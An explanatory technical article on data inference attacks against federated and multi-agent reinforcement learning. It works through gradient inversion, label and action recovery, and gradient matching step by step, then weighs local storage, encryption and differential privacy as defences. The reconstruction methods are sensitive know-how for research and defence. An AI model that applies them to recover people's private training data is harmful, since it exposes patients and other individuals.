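# Data inference attacks on federated and multi-agent learning, and what local storage, encryption and noise each prevent

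## What cooperating learners send each other, and who can read it

Federated learning and cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning both train machine-learning systems on the experience of several parties. In federated learning, each party trains a common model on its own data and sends out only the resulting changes to the model. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several decision-making programs (agents) learn by trial and error to act as a team, and they send each other estimates, model parameters or messages while they learn. A *shared value* is any number or set of numbers that a learner sends during such joint training.

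Learners compute the values they share from private data, and those values sometimes depend on the data very closely. In a data inference attack, an adversary uses the shared values to infer the data or some fact about it. The three main defences are keeping the raw data where it arose, encrypting what the learners send, and adding random noise to what they send. Which attacks each defence stops depends mostly on who is reading the shared values and what they want to know.

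Suppose three hospitals share a campus, and each owns a delivery robot that carries medicines and blood samples between the buildings. The robots' cameras film patients and staff, and the delivery logs show which ward ordered what. The hospitals could use federated learning to train a model that recognises obstacles such as beds and wheelchairs, and reinforcement learning to teach the robots to plan routes without blocking each other's way to the lifts. They want to train on the experience of all three robots, but none wants to hand over its footage.

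### One round of federated learning

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on some examples. The *gradient* lists how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Training repeatedly uses the gradient to move every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.

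McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, spread this procedure over many devices and gave federated learning its name. They had in mind phones and the photographs and typed text stored on them. In each round, a central server chooses some participants, called clients, and sends them the current model. Each client computes an update from its own data and returns it. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and changes the model accordingly. With phones, the server picks hundreds or thousands of clients per round. Between institutions such as hospitals, the usual number is five to ten, according to *The Federation Strikes Back*, a survey of privacy attacks and defences by Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2024).

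The two standard procedures differ in how much work a client does before it reports. In FedSGD it computes one gradient, on one batch of data, and sends that. If client $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ examples and its gradient is $g_k$, the server turns the model $w_t$ into

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Say the hospitals hold 600, 300 and 100 photographs, and their gradients for one particular parameter are 2, 1 and −4. The weighted average is 1.1, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the parameter falls by 0.11.

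A client could also take the gradient step itself and return the adjusted model. As McMahan and colleagues point out, the server then gets exactly the same average. Anyone who reads the returned model and knows the old model and the learning rate can still recover the gradient by subtracting the returned model from the old one and dividing by the learning rate.

In FedAvg, a client takes many training steps before it sends anything. The hospital with 600 photographs might go through them five times in batches of 50, which makes 60 steps, and then send only the total change. FedAvg was designed to save communication, and in the experiments of McMahan and colleagues it cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. Zhao and colleagues note that it also affects privacy, because the server sees the model before and after a client's local training but none of the states in between.

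### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The route-planning task has no labelled examples, so the robot learns by trying actions and receiving a score. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard model. The environment is always in some *state*, here the positions of the three robots, the lifts and the waiting orders. The agent, here a robot, picks an *action*, such as driving on or calling a lift. It then receives a *reward*, say a point for each delivery made on time, and the environment moves to a new state. The state, action, reward and next state together make up a *transition*. The transitions of a whole run, from loading bay to ward and back, form a *trajectory*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. The aim is a policy that earns as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards reduced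 by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes a cooperative setting in which each agent gets only its own observation of the state, while the team receives a joint reward. A robot in a corridor, for example, does not see the whole campus. Since a single observation may reveal little about the state, each agent's policy usually uses its history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far.

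Many methods learn a *Q-value*, an estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. They improve the estimate by moving it towards a *target value*:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received and the second term is the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. If a robot earns a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the best next action has a Q-value of 5, the target is 5.5. A current estimate of 5 is then 0.5 too low, so training raises it. Agents commonly keep old transitions in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it. Other methods train one network, the *actor*, to represent the policy and another, the *critic*, to estimate how good states or actions are. The actor learns from the critic's estimates, so the critic is needed only during training.

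### What cooperating agents send

The simplest way to train a team of agents is to send all their data to one place. In centralised training with decentralised execution, a central trainer may see the global state, the joint actions and every agent's internal memory, and after training each agent acts on its own observations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names this the dominant paradigm for cooperative agents. Whoever holds the replay buffer already has the transitions and doesn't need an inference attack to get them. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that people typically assume central training runs in a simulator. Much of this research therefore exposes no patient data, but robots that learn from real deliveries can expose it.

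Agents can send gradients or model parameters instead, as in federated learning. In the federated reinforcement learning that Cheruiyot and colleagues describe, each agent trains on its own experience for a while and sends its parameters to a server, which returns the averaged parameters. The hospitals follow the same procedure, but train on photographs rather than transitions.

A third possibility is to send Q-values. The value decomposition network (VDN) writes the team's Q-value as a sum with one term per agent, and each agent computes its term from its own history $h_i$ and action $a_i$ alone. In Amato's account, training reduces the squared difference between

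$$\sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = r + \gamma \sum_i \max_{a'_i} Q_i(h'_i, a'_i)$$

where $h'_i$ is the agent's history one step later. The formula asks for very little from each robot. A trainer that knows the team reward needs two numbers per robot and step: the Q-value of the action that the robot took, and the best Q-value at the next step. It can send back the difference between the two sides, and each robot can adjust its own network with that. Amato's version of the algorithm does not work this way, since it stores joint observations and actions in a common buffer, but nothing in the arithmetic requires the observations to travel.

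Some teams of agents learn without a server. *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) places the agents on a communication network in which each can talk only to its neighbours. Every agent trains its own critic and shares it with its neighbours, and repeated averaging (consensus or gossip averaging) brings the critics into agreement. All agents in this model see the state and everybody's actions, so the rewards are the only private data an attacker could try to infer. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) also has agents send their neighbours only critic parameters, over links that may change with time. Privacy is sometimes an explicit motive for such designs. *Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) suggests giving each agent only part of the reward function, so that no single agent has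 the full criterion behind the policy.

Agents may also learn what to tell each other. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) gave agents with private observations a narrow channel and no language, and trained them until useful messages emerged. In one of their two methods, DIAL, agents exchange real-valued messages during training and gradients flow back from the recipient to the sender, so information travels both ways. After training, agents send discrete symbols instead. DIAL adds random noise to its training messages to help the agents learn, not to keep the messages secret.

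*A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) finds that most methods for learning messages use a neural network to encode an agent's past observations or actions, while a few send the observations as they are. Others send intended actions, current action probabilities or plans. Some systems send the messages straight to other agents, and others send them to a central proxy that combines them. Agents often send their hidden state, the internal memory of their network, which according to *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) encodes both the observation history and information relevant to the policy. Unlike gradients or critic parameters, these messages continue after training, for as long as the agents operate.

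### Who can read it, and what they can do

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, groups adversaries by where they have access to the system: clients, the server, the engineers who receive output models, and the outside world, which receives the deployed model. An eavesdropper on the connection also belongs on this list, and a central trainer of robots has the same access as a server.

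| Adversary | What it can read | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious server | Every update, in every round | Store the updates and analyse them, while following the protocol |
| Malicious server | The same | Also alter the model it sends out, or the training process |
| Fellow participant | The common model in each round it joins; neighbours' critic parameters and messages | Analyse these; if malicious, also send false updates |
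| Eavesdropper on the line | Whatever travels unencrypted | Listen; an active one also changes messages in transit |
| Recipient of the finished model | The model's answers, or its parameters too | Query the model and examine it at leisure |

The term "honest-but-curious" is best understood as a limit on an attacker's powers. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), a retrospective by Google researchers, describes an attacker who cannot deploy new code on the server but might store and process all the data it receives. This could be an intruder who copies the server's records or an employee with read access. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a malicious server may also change the parameters or even the architecture of the model that clients receive, so that the updates they return reveal more than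 they otherwise would.

A participant sees less than the server, but in a small group not much less. In a group of three hospitals, each receives the shared model before and after a round and knows its own update. If it also knows the weights in the average, it can subtract its own share, leaving the combined update of the other two. Two hospitals that pool their knowledge can then isolate the third's update. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) excludes the case where the server colludes with all clients but one, calling it hardly realistic when clients are many and far apart. That is reasonable for phones, but with three hospitals the server would need to collude with only two.

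Surveys disagree about whether a participant who cheats threatens the others' privacy. Zhao and colleagues treat clients who send false updates as a danger to the model's quality and not directly to privacy. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), however, lists an attack that tampers with the model to learn about other participants' training data. Both describe the same tampering, but they differ in what the attacker does with the model that comes back.

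The finished model may go to someone with no connection to the training, such as a fourth hospital that buys the obstacle detector. A recipient that can only submit pictures and read the answers has *black-box* access, and one that can also inspect the parameters has *white-box* access. Some systems trust the server and guard only against such outsiders. *Private Retrieval, Computing and Learning* (2021) distinguishes this arrangement, where the server is trustworthy and the analyst is curious, from one where both are curious.

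### What the adversary wants

*Reconstruction* attacks try to recover the data itself, such as a photograph from a hospital ward or, in reinforcement learning, the observations, actions and rewards from a delivery run. Reconstruction from a gradient is called *gradient inversion*. Researchers judge it by how closely the recovered image resembles the original, or by the share of recovered images that are recognisable.

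*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) defines *membership inference* as determining whether a particular record was part of the training data. The attack can cause harm even though the adversary already has the record. For example, if the record is a photograph of a known person in the corridor of an oncology clinic, learning that the clinic's robot trained on it indicates that the person was there.

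Membership inference is usually scored by accuracy on a test set that is half members and half non-members, where guessing gets 50%. This average can hide a serious leak that affects only a few people. Zhao and colleagues therefore also describe a stricter measure, which is the share of members the attack finds when its false-alarm rate is fixed at, say, one in a thousand. If it finds one in a thousand members, it does no better than chance. If it finds one in a hundred, then with equal numbers of members and non-members, it is right about ten times as often as it is wrong when it labels someone a member.

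*Property inference* looks for a general fact about a participant's data that the model was never meant to predict. The obstacle detector does not need to recognize protective gowns, yet an adversary might infer from one hospital's updates that many people in its footage wear them, and hence that the hospital has an outbreak. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that Luca Melis and colleagues demonstrated such leakage for attributes that had no correlation with the task. Such an attack can do damage without revealing any individual's record.

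All three goals depend on what counts as one private unit. It can be a single record, such as one photograph or one transition in reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, a whole trajectory is a more natural unit than a transition, because each transition ends in the state where the next one starts, and hiding one step of a route leaves the steps on either side visible. The unit can also be a whole participant, such as a hospital or robot, with everything it contributed. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* lists attacks that infer the membership of data owners instead of records. A patient whom two robots filmed on twenty occasions falls between a record and a participant. A privacy guarantee for single records is weaker than one for participants, since one participant usually supplies many records.

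### What each defence changes

**Local storage** keeps raw data off the channel. The footage stays in each hospital, and the server holds only updates, which it can discard after use. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* says this brings a real practical gain, because an update contains no more information about a user than the raw data does and typically much less, but adds that it brings no formal guarantee. McMahan and colleagues had pointed out in 2016 that in a simple model based on word counts, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words a person typed. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) still states in its background section that updates do not reflect personal information about users, although it lists gradient leakage among the threats. *SecureDrive-FL* (2026), a proposal for training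 driver-monitoring systems, reaches the sounder conclusion that keeping data local is insufficient by itself.

**Encryption** limits who can read a message. Encrypting the connection stops eavesdroppers from reading messages, but the server has the key and can still read them. *Secure aggregation* is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the sum of the clients' updates but not the individual updates. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a server add up numbers while they remain encrypted, and whoever holds the key can read the result. In every case someone eventually reads a result, and encryption does not reduce what can be inferred from it.

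Adding enough random **noise** to the updates, to their sum or to the messages obscures what any one record or participant contributed to the readable result. *Differential privacy* is the standard way to measure this effect. It guarantees that the output would be almost as likely if one record, or one participant, were different. The guarantee also covers the finished model, which encryption does not protect once people can use it. If each hospital adds its own noise before sending its update, it need not trust the server, but the noise from all three adds up and makes the model worse. If the server adds noise once, to the average, the model is better, but the hospitals have to trust the server with their exact updates. Daly and colleagues describe a compromise in which each client adds a little noise and secure aggregation shows the server only the noisy sum.

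## What a gradient reveals about the data behind it

A hospital that keeps its footage on site during federated learning still sends out a gradient, and in some networks anyone who reads it can recover the input by dividing one part of the gradient by another. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017) pointed out that an earlier joint training system could leak local data to an honest-but-curious server. In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) credit that group with early proofs that inputs can be recovered from the gradients of a single neuron or layer, and extend the result to deeper networks.

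### One example and one neuron

A neuron in a *fully connected* layer multiplies every input to the layer by a weight, sums the products and adds one more parameter, the bias. With two inputs it computes

$$z = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$$

The later layers see only $z$, so the loss depends on these three parameters only through $z$. Let $c$ be the rate at which the loss changes with $z$. A small increase in $w_1$ raises $z$ by $x_1$ times as much, and a small increase in $b$ raises $z$ by exactly as much. Hence

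$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = c\,x_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = c$$

If a neuron's input is (0.3, 0.8) and the derivative of the loss with respect to its output before activation is $c = -0.5$, the client sends the weight gradients −0.15 and −0.40 and the bias gradient −0.5. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient gives 0.3 and 0.8, which is the input. The attacker doesn't need to know the label or the other layers, because they affect only $c$, which cancels in the division.

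The division fails when $c$ is zero. This happens often in networks with rectified linear units (ReLU), which output zero whenever $z$ is negative. A small change in $z$ then has no effect on the loss, so both gradients are zero. But a layer has many neurons that all receive the same input, and one active neuron is enough to recover it.

Geiping and colleagues prove that one layer with biases is enough to expose the input to a stack of fully connected layers beneath it, even if those layers have no biases. The attacker first recovers the input to the layer with biases, then uses the known weights to compute how the loss changes with that input. This result replaces the missing bias gradient in the layer below, and the attacker repeats the step layer by layer down to the data. The proof requires that the loss respond to at least one output of each layer.

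If the fully connected layer comes first, as it can in a network for patient records, the ratio gives the attacker the record itself. Image classifiers usually start with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, and end with fully connected ones. In these networks, the ratio gives only the features that the earlier layers extracted, which carry some information about the picture.

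### What a batch mixes together

Clients usually compute a gradient on several examples at once. Each example $x_i$ has its own value $c_i$ at the neuron, and the client sends only the sums:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \sum_i c_i\, x_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \sum_i c_i$$

Suppose the batch also contains the input (0.9, 0.2), with $c = 0.2$. The weight gradients become 0.03 and −0.36, the bias gradient becomes −0.3, and the ratio is (−0.1, 1.2). If the inputs are brightness values between 0 and 1, this ratio can't be a picture because both values are out of range. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) shows that the ratio is always an affine combination of the inputs, a weighted sum whose weights add up to one. Some weights can be negative, and here they are 5/3 for the first input and −2/3 for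 the second.

Mixing hides the examples less well than this small case suggests, because every neuron in the layer mixes the same examples in different proportions. Eight photographs can produce at most eight independent mixtures, so if nobody has added noise, the server can normally infer the batch size from the number of independent rows in the weight gradient (its rank). The mixtures also narrow the search for the images. Eight colour images of 32 by 32 pixels contain 24,576 unknown numbers. If at least eight neurons have a non-zero bias gradient and their mixtures are sufficiently independent, the server can compute a seven-dimensional space that contains all eight images, and 56 numbers are enough to locate them in it.

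ReLU neurons can undo the mixing. If only one photograph in the batch activates a neuron, every other $c_i$ there is zero and the ratio equals that photograph. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) extends this to neurons that more than one photograph activates. The attacker works out the label of the recovered photograph, runs the photograph through the known model and subtracts its exact contribution from the whole gradient. A neuron that two photographs activated may now have only one left, which the attacker can recover and subtract too. The step that finds the label also tests whether a ratio is a real photograph or a mixture, so the attacker doesn't need the original data to tell them apart.

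### How the last layer gives away the label

A classifier typically computes one score per class. The *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities $p_k$, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The derivative of this loss with respect to the score of class $k$ is $p_k$ for a wrong class and $p_k - 1$ for the correct one. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, only the correct class has a negative derivative.

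Suppose the obstacle detector assigns a photograph probabilities of 0.2 for a bed, 0.5 for a wheelchair and 0.3 for a person, and the correct label is "person". The derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the three class scores are then 0.2, 0.5 and −0.7. If the last layer has biases, these are its bias gradients, and the only negative value reveals the label.

*iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) shows that the gradient reveals the label even without biases. Each class has its own row of weights, and the gradient of a row is the class's derivative multiplied by the features that enter the layer. The features are the same for every row, so the gradient of the correct class's row points in the opposite direction to all the others. This holds for any network that trains on this loss with a single correct class, at any stage of training.

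The rule needs the gradient of a single example. A second photograph, of a bed, which the detector already recognises with probability 0.9, has derivatives −0.1, 0.06 and 0.04. Summed over both photographs, the derivatives are 0.1, 0.56 and −0.66. The derivative for "person" is still negative, which reveals that label, but the one for "bed" is now positive, so the rule misses it. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi report that earlier methods for batches recovered only summary statistics of the labels, not which label belonged to which example.

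*Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) combines the label pattern with the ratio. It approximates the summed weight and bias gradients for each class in a mini-batch, then divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient to estimate the input to the fully connected layer. The estimate is accurate only to the extent that one example dominates the sum for its class.

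### Searching for data that fit the gradient

For convolutional networks and large batches, division often isn't enough. *Gradient matching* replaces it with a search. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced the method. The attacker knows the model's parameters $W$ and the observed gradient $g$, and proceeds as follows:

1. Fill a dummy input $x'$ and a dummy label $y'$ with random numbers.
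2. Compute the gradient that the model would produce for them.
3. Measure its distance from the observed gradient.
4. Change the dummy input and label slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, and repeat from step 2.

In symbols, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{x',\,y'} \;\bigl\lVert \nabla_W L(x', y') - g \bigr\rVert^2$$

In the one-neuron example, the observed gradient is (−0.15, −0.40, −0.5). A dummy input of (0.5, 0.5) that gives $c = -0.4$ produces (−0.20, −0.20, −0.4), which is a squared distance of 0.0525 from the observed gradient. The true input and label bring the distance to zero. For text, the attacker searches for the lists of numbers that represent the words, then finds the real word nearest to each result.

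The attack keeps the model fixed and adjusts trial data until the gradient it produces matches the observed one. It works in principle on any model in which the attacker can compute how the gradient changes with the input. The original version needed a smooth network, so Zhu and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smoother function.

Geiping and colleagues changed the measure of fit. They argue that the length of a gradient mainly indicates how well the model already handles an example, while the direction carries information about the example itself. Their attacker therefore ignores length and compares directions by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

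$$\min_{x' \in [0,1]^n} \; 1 - \frac{\langle \nabla_W L(x', y),\, g \rangle}{\lVert \nabla_W L(x', y)\rVert \,\lVert g \rVert} + \alpha\, \mathrm{TV}(x')$$

The last term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it steers the search towards smooth pictures rather than speckled ones. This is a *prior*, meaning knowledge the attacker has about the data before reading any gradient. Geiping and colleagues take the label as known, since the last layer reveals it. Later attacks use stronger priors, such as a generative model that produces only realistic images. Bouros and Liavas object that such a model needs training data similar to the victim's, which an attacker may not have.

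A close gradient match doesn't prove that the attacker has found the right data, because different inputs can produce the same gradient. If a model fits several examples perfectly, for instance, all their gradients are zero. The search can also stall at a poor solution, so attackers often restart it from new random numbers. Batches complicate the search further because the gradient is the same whatever the order of the examples, and eight images have 40,320 possible orderings. Zhu and colleagues found that searching over the whole batch at once converged too slowly, so they updated one dummy example at a time.

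### What several local steps add

In the attacks described so far, the attacker has a gradient. In FedSGD this is always true, even if the client returns a model, because the gradient can be recovered from the change in the model. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) confirmed that after one local step this recovered gradient was identical to the one the client computed. It also pointed out that the change in the global model reveals the gradient of all participants' examples taken together, so a server that learns only the average still has a gradient, though of a larger batch.

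FedAvg breaks this equality. After $T$ local steps with learning rate $\eta$, the total change is

$$w_0 - w_T = \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla L_t(w_t)$$

where $L_t$ is the loss on the batch of step $t$. Each gradient in the sum comes from a different model and possibly from a different batch, and all but the first of these models stay hidden from the server. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, also breaks the link between update and gradient, as do optimisers that adapt the step size.

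Extra training steps don't protect a client with a single example. At a neuron that receives the raw input, every plain gradient step changes the weights by some multiple of $x$ and the bias by the same multiple of 1. The total changes have the same form, so dividing the weight change by the bias change still gives $x$, unless the steps cancel out. With several examples, however, the weight change is a mixture whose proportions vary from step to step. A photograph that was the only one to activate a neuron at the start may be one of several a few steps later, because the weights have changed. *No More Guessing* (2026) reports this drift for an attack that relies on isolating examples, though the attack still recovered part of the data.

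Gradient matching has another problem when a client takes several local steps, because the average of their gradients may not point in the direction of any one of them. For example, the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) points along (1, 1). Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, gave a hypothetical attacker the private images and every hidden intermediate model, then looked for the single model whose gradient best matched the direction of the whole update. The mismatch (one minus the cosine of the angle) was 0.024 after 100 steps and 0.045 after 250. Averaging the gradients at two points on a fitted curve between the first and last models reduced the mismatch to 0.008 and 0.014.

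To handle the hidden steps, Geiping and colleagues simulate the client's whole local training on dummy data and adjust that data to match the client's final change to the model. *AGIC* (2022) argues that this takes more computation as the number of steps grows, and that an attacker who has inferred the labels cannot tell which mini-batch each belongs to. Another approach estimates the gradient at a few models between the known ones from before and after local training. *NL-SME* (2025) uses two such intermediate models, while Ghosh and Bhattacharya use seven.

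Early attacks were mostly tested on single gradients. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) presents its attack as the first to succeed on realistic FedAvg updates, computed over many passes and batches. More recently, *SOMP* (2026) recovered most of the words in training text from a language model's updates after 20 local passes. FedAvg makes inversion harder and more computationally intensive, but it does not guarantee that inversion will fail.

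### The action and the target in deep Q-learning

A robot trained by reinforcement learning has no labels, but its gradient has a similar structure. *Privacy Risks in Reinforcement Learning for Household Robots* (Li, Ding and Zhao, 2023) works out this structure for two standard algorithms. The first is deep Q-learning, in which a network takes in the state and outputs one Q-value for each possible action.

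The robot has tried only one action, so it compares only that action's Q-value with the target value $y$. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(Q(s,a) - y)^2$, the derivative is $Q(s,a) - y$ at the action taken and zero at every other action. These derivatives are also the bias gradients of the last layer. Suppose the Q-values are 1.2 for driving on, 0.4 for calling a lift and 0.9 for waiting. The robot calls a lift, and the target is 1.0. The last-layer bias gradient is

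$$(0,\; 0.4 - 1.0,\; 0) = (0,\; -0.6,\; 0)$$

The position of the non-zero entry shows that the robot called a lift, and its value shows that the Q-value was 0.6 too low. To find the target, the attacker also needs the Q-value, which depends on the state, but it can compute this from the last layer alone. Suppose this layer has two input features, with values 0.2 and 0.5. The weight gradients for "call a lift" are then −0.12 and −0.30, and dividing them by −0.6 gives the features. The attacker knows the model, so it knows the weights for this action, say 1.0 and 0.2, and the bias, say 0.1. It computes a Q-value of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4 and a target of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0.

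This leaves the camera image, which the attacker generally has to find by search. Li and colleagues do this by gradient matching without the unknown target, which the attacker would otherwise need to compute a loss for its dummy image. For a single transition, the last-layer bias gradient shows how the loss changes with each output. The attacker can backpropagate these values through the network in place of the loss to obtain the dummy gradient. The same substitution works for other reinforcement-learning algorithms.

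As in classification, batches make the gradient harder to interpret. A robot that trains on 32 transitions from its replay buffer adds up 32 errors, and most or all entries of the bias gradient will be non-zero. Li and colleagues suggest trying every combination of actions and keeping the one that best matches the gradient. With seven possible actions and 32 transitions, there are about 2.8 million combinations, and each would need its own search. Even with one transition, the gradient is zero if the Q-value already equals the target, so an attacker can recover neither the action nor the state.

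### The action and the return in policy-gradient methods

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without going through Q-values. In the simplest, REINFORCE, the network outputs a score for each action, softmax turns the scores into probabilities $\pi_k$, and training makes the action taken more likely in proportion to the *return* $R$, the discounted sum of the rewards that followed. The loss for one step is $-R \log \pi_a$, where $a$ is the action taken. This is the classifier's loss with the action in place of the label and the return as a multiplier, so the last-layer bias gradient for action $k$ is

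$$R\,(\pi_k - 1) \;\text{ if } k = a, \qquad R\,\pi_k \;\text{ otherwise}$$

If the action probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the agent takes the second action with a return of 2, the gradient is (1.0, −1.4, 0.4). The chosen action's entry equals minus the sum of the others, so with three or more actions it is the largest in absolute value, whatever the sign of the return. To find the return, the attacker recovers the features from the last layer as before, computes the probabilities from them, and divides −1.4 by 0.3 − 1 to get 2.

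The loss often includes an *entropy* term that rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. This term depends on the probabilities but not on the action or the return, so Li and colleagues compute its gradient and subtract it before analyzing the rest of the gradient.

*Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (Bhujel, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result for A2C and PPO, two widely used successors of REINFORCE. Both replace the return with the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the agent expected. The two algorithms produce the same gradient at the model the server has just sent out, so one attack works on both. The proof shows that the action can be recovered from the last layer's weight gradients, and it still holds with a small enough entropy term.

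The theorem has two exceptions. The first is when there are only two actions, because the entries of the gradient are then equal in size and opposite in sign. For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the gradient (−0.4, 0.4) could come from the first action with an advantage of 1, or from the second with an advantage of −2/3. The attacker then needs the sign of the advantage from another source, such as the gradient of the critic, which shows whether the outcome was better or worse than estimated. The second exception is when the chosen action has probability 1. Every entry is then zero, so the gradient of the policy's last layer doesn't reveal the action. At a probability of 0.99 and an advantage of 2, however, the entry for the chosen action is −0.02, which is small but readable if nobody has added noise.

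An attacker who has two successive returns can also compute the reward between them, because the return at one step is the reward plus the discounted return from the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9 and successive returns of 2 and 1.5, the reward is 2 − 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.65.

### Why the reward and the next state stay ambiguous

Q-learning doesn't give up the reward so easily. The reward and the next state affect the gradient only through the target, and the agent treats the target as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. They therefore leave no trace of their own. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 0.1 followed by a state worth 1.0 gives

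$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 1.0 = 1.0$$

and a reward of 0.55 followed by a state worth 0.5 gives

$$0.55 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1.0$$

If the two transitions have the same state and action, they produce exactly the same gradient, as does every other pair that adds up to 1.0. Even an attacker who knows the next state's value may not know which state it is, since many states can have the same value.

*Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (He and Anle, 2025) calls the false candidates pseudo-solutions. A better search doesn't remove them, because they match the gradient perfectly. Only knowledge from outside the gradient can rule them out, so the paper adds penalties to gradient matching for states far from the average of known states, rewards outside the possible range, and next states that disagree with a model of how the environment behaves.

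Knowing the possible rewards can help an attacker a lot when there are only a few. If a delivery earns either 0 or 1 and the target is 1.0, the next state must be worth either 1.11 or 0, so the attacker has only two cases to consider. If the reward can be anything between 0 and 0.3, the next state could be worth anything from 0.78 to 1.11.

An attacker who has recovered the state and the action can use a model of the environment to work out the reward. The attacker predicts the next state, computes its value with the agent's target network, and subtracts the discounted value from the target. If the predicted value is 1.0, the reward was 0.1. An error of 0.1 in the predicted value puts the reward off by 0.09. Such a model is easier to get for a robot in an empty corridor than for one that moves around patients and beds. He and Anle assume that the attacker can train one in advance and already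 has 0.3% of the training data. They prove that the penalties confine the solutions to those that fit both the gradient and the prior knowledge, which rules out many false transitions but doesn't guarantee that only one remains.

The attacker does not need the outside knowledge in two situations. At the last step of a run there is no next state, so the target is the reward. And if agents send a gradient for every step in order, the next gradient may reveal the next state, since successive transitions overlap. The attacker can then compute that state's value and subtract it from the target. Earlier gradients also help recover the state, since consecutive camera images show much of the same scene, and Bhujel and colleagues prove that using them can never increase the smallest achievable average error. If the three robots receive a joint reward, recovering it from one robot's gradients reveals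 it for all of them. A replay buffer breaks the sequence, because the robot draws old transitions at random and the next gradient usually belongs to an unrelated moment.

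## What values and parameters passed between agents reveal

Agents that send each other Q-values or critic parameters instead of gradients still leak information. In a small team, a curious teammate can sometimes reconstruct the exact private experience behind these messages.

### One number per robot and step

In a value decomposition network (VDN), the team's Q-value is the sum of the agents' own. Gohari, Hale and Topcu (2023), in *Privacy-Engineered Value Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, work out how each agent can compute its own part of the gradient. Let

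$$m_i = \gamma \max_{a'_i} Q_i(h'_i, a'_i) - Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

be agent $i$'s discounted best next Q-value minus the Q-value of the action it took. If $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters of its network, the gradient of the squared error is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = -2\,\Bigl(r + \sum_j m_j\Bigr)\,\frac{\partial Q_i(h_i, a_i)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The bracket is the team's target value minus its Q-value, which is the same number for every agent. The last factor depends only on agent $i$'s own network and experience. The best next Q-value adds nothing to the derivative because training treats the target as fixed.

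Suppose the three robots earn a team reward of 1 and their values of $m_i$ are −0.5, 0.2 and −0.4. The bracket is then 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.3, and each robot multiplies its local factor by −0.6. The result is exactly the gradient a central trainer with all the robots' data would have computed, although no robot has sent an observation, an action or a parameter. The split depends on VDN simply adding the Q-values, and Gohari and colleagues leave methods that combine them in other ways to future work.

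### What a teammate can learn from that number

Gohari and colleagues warn that $m_i$ correlates with private experience, and they hide it with secret sharing so that each agent learns only the sum. If the robots broadcast $m_i$ instead, the loss of privacy depends largely on whether the recipient knows the sender's network.

A recipient who doesn't know the sender's Q-network can't rule out any observation from the message alone. If that message is the discounted best next Q-value minus the current one, then with a discount factor of 0.9, a message of −0.5 could come from a next value of 5 and a current value of 5, or from 1 and 1.4. Even the correct pair of Q-values wouldn't identify the observation, because for any observation, some network would produce those values.

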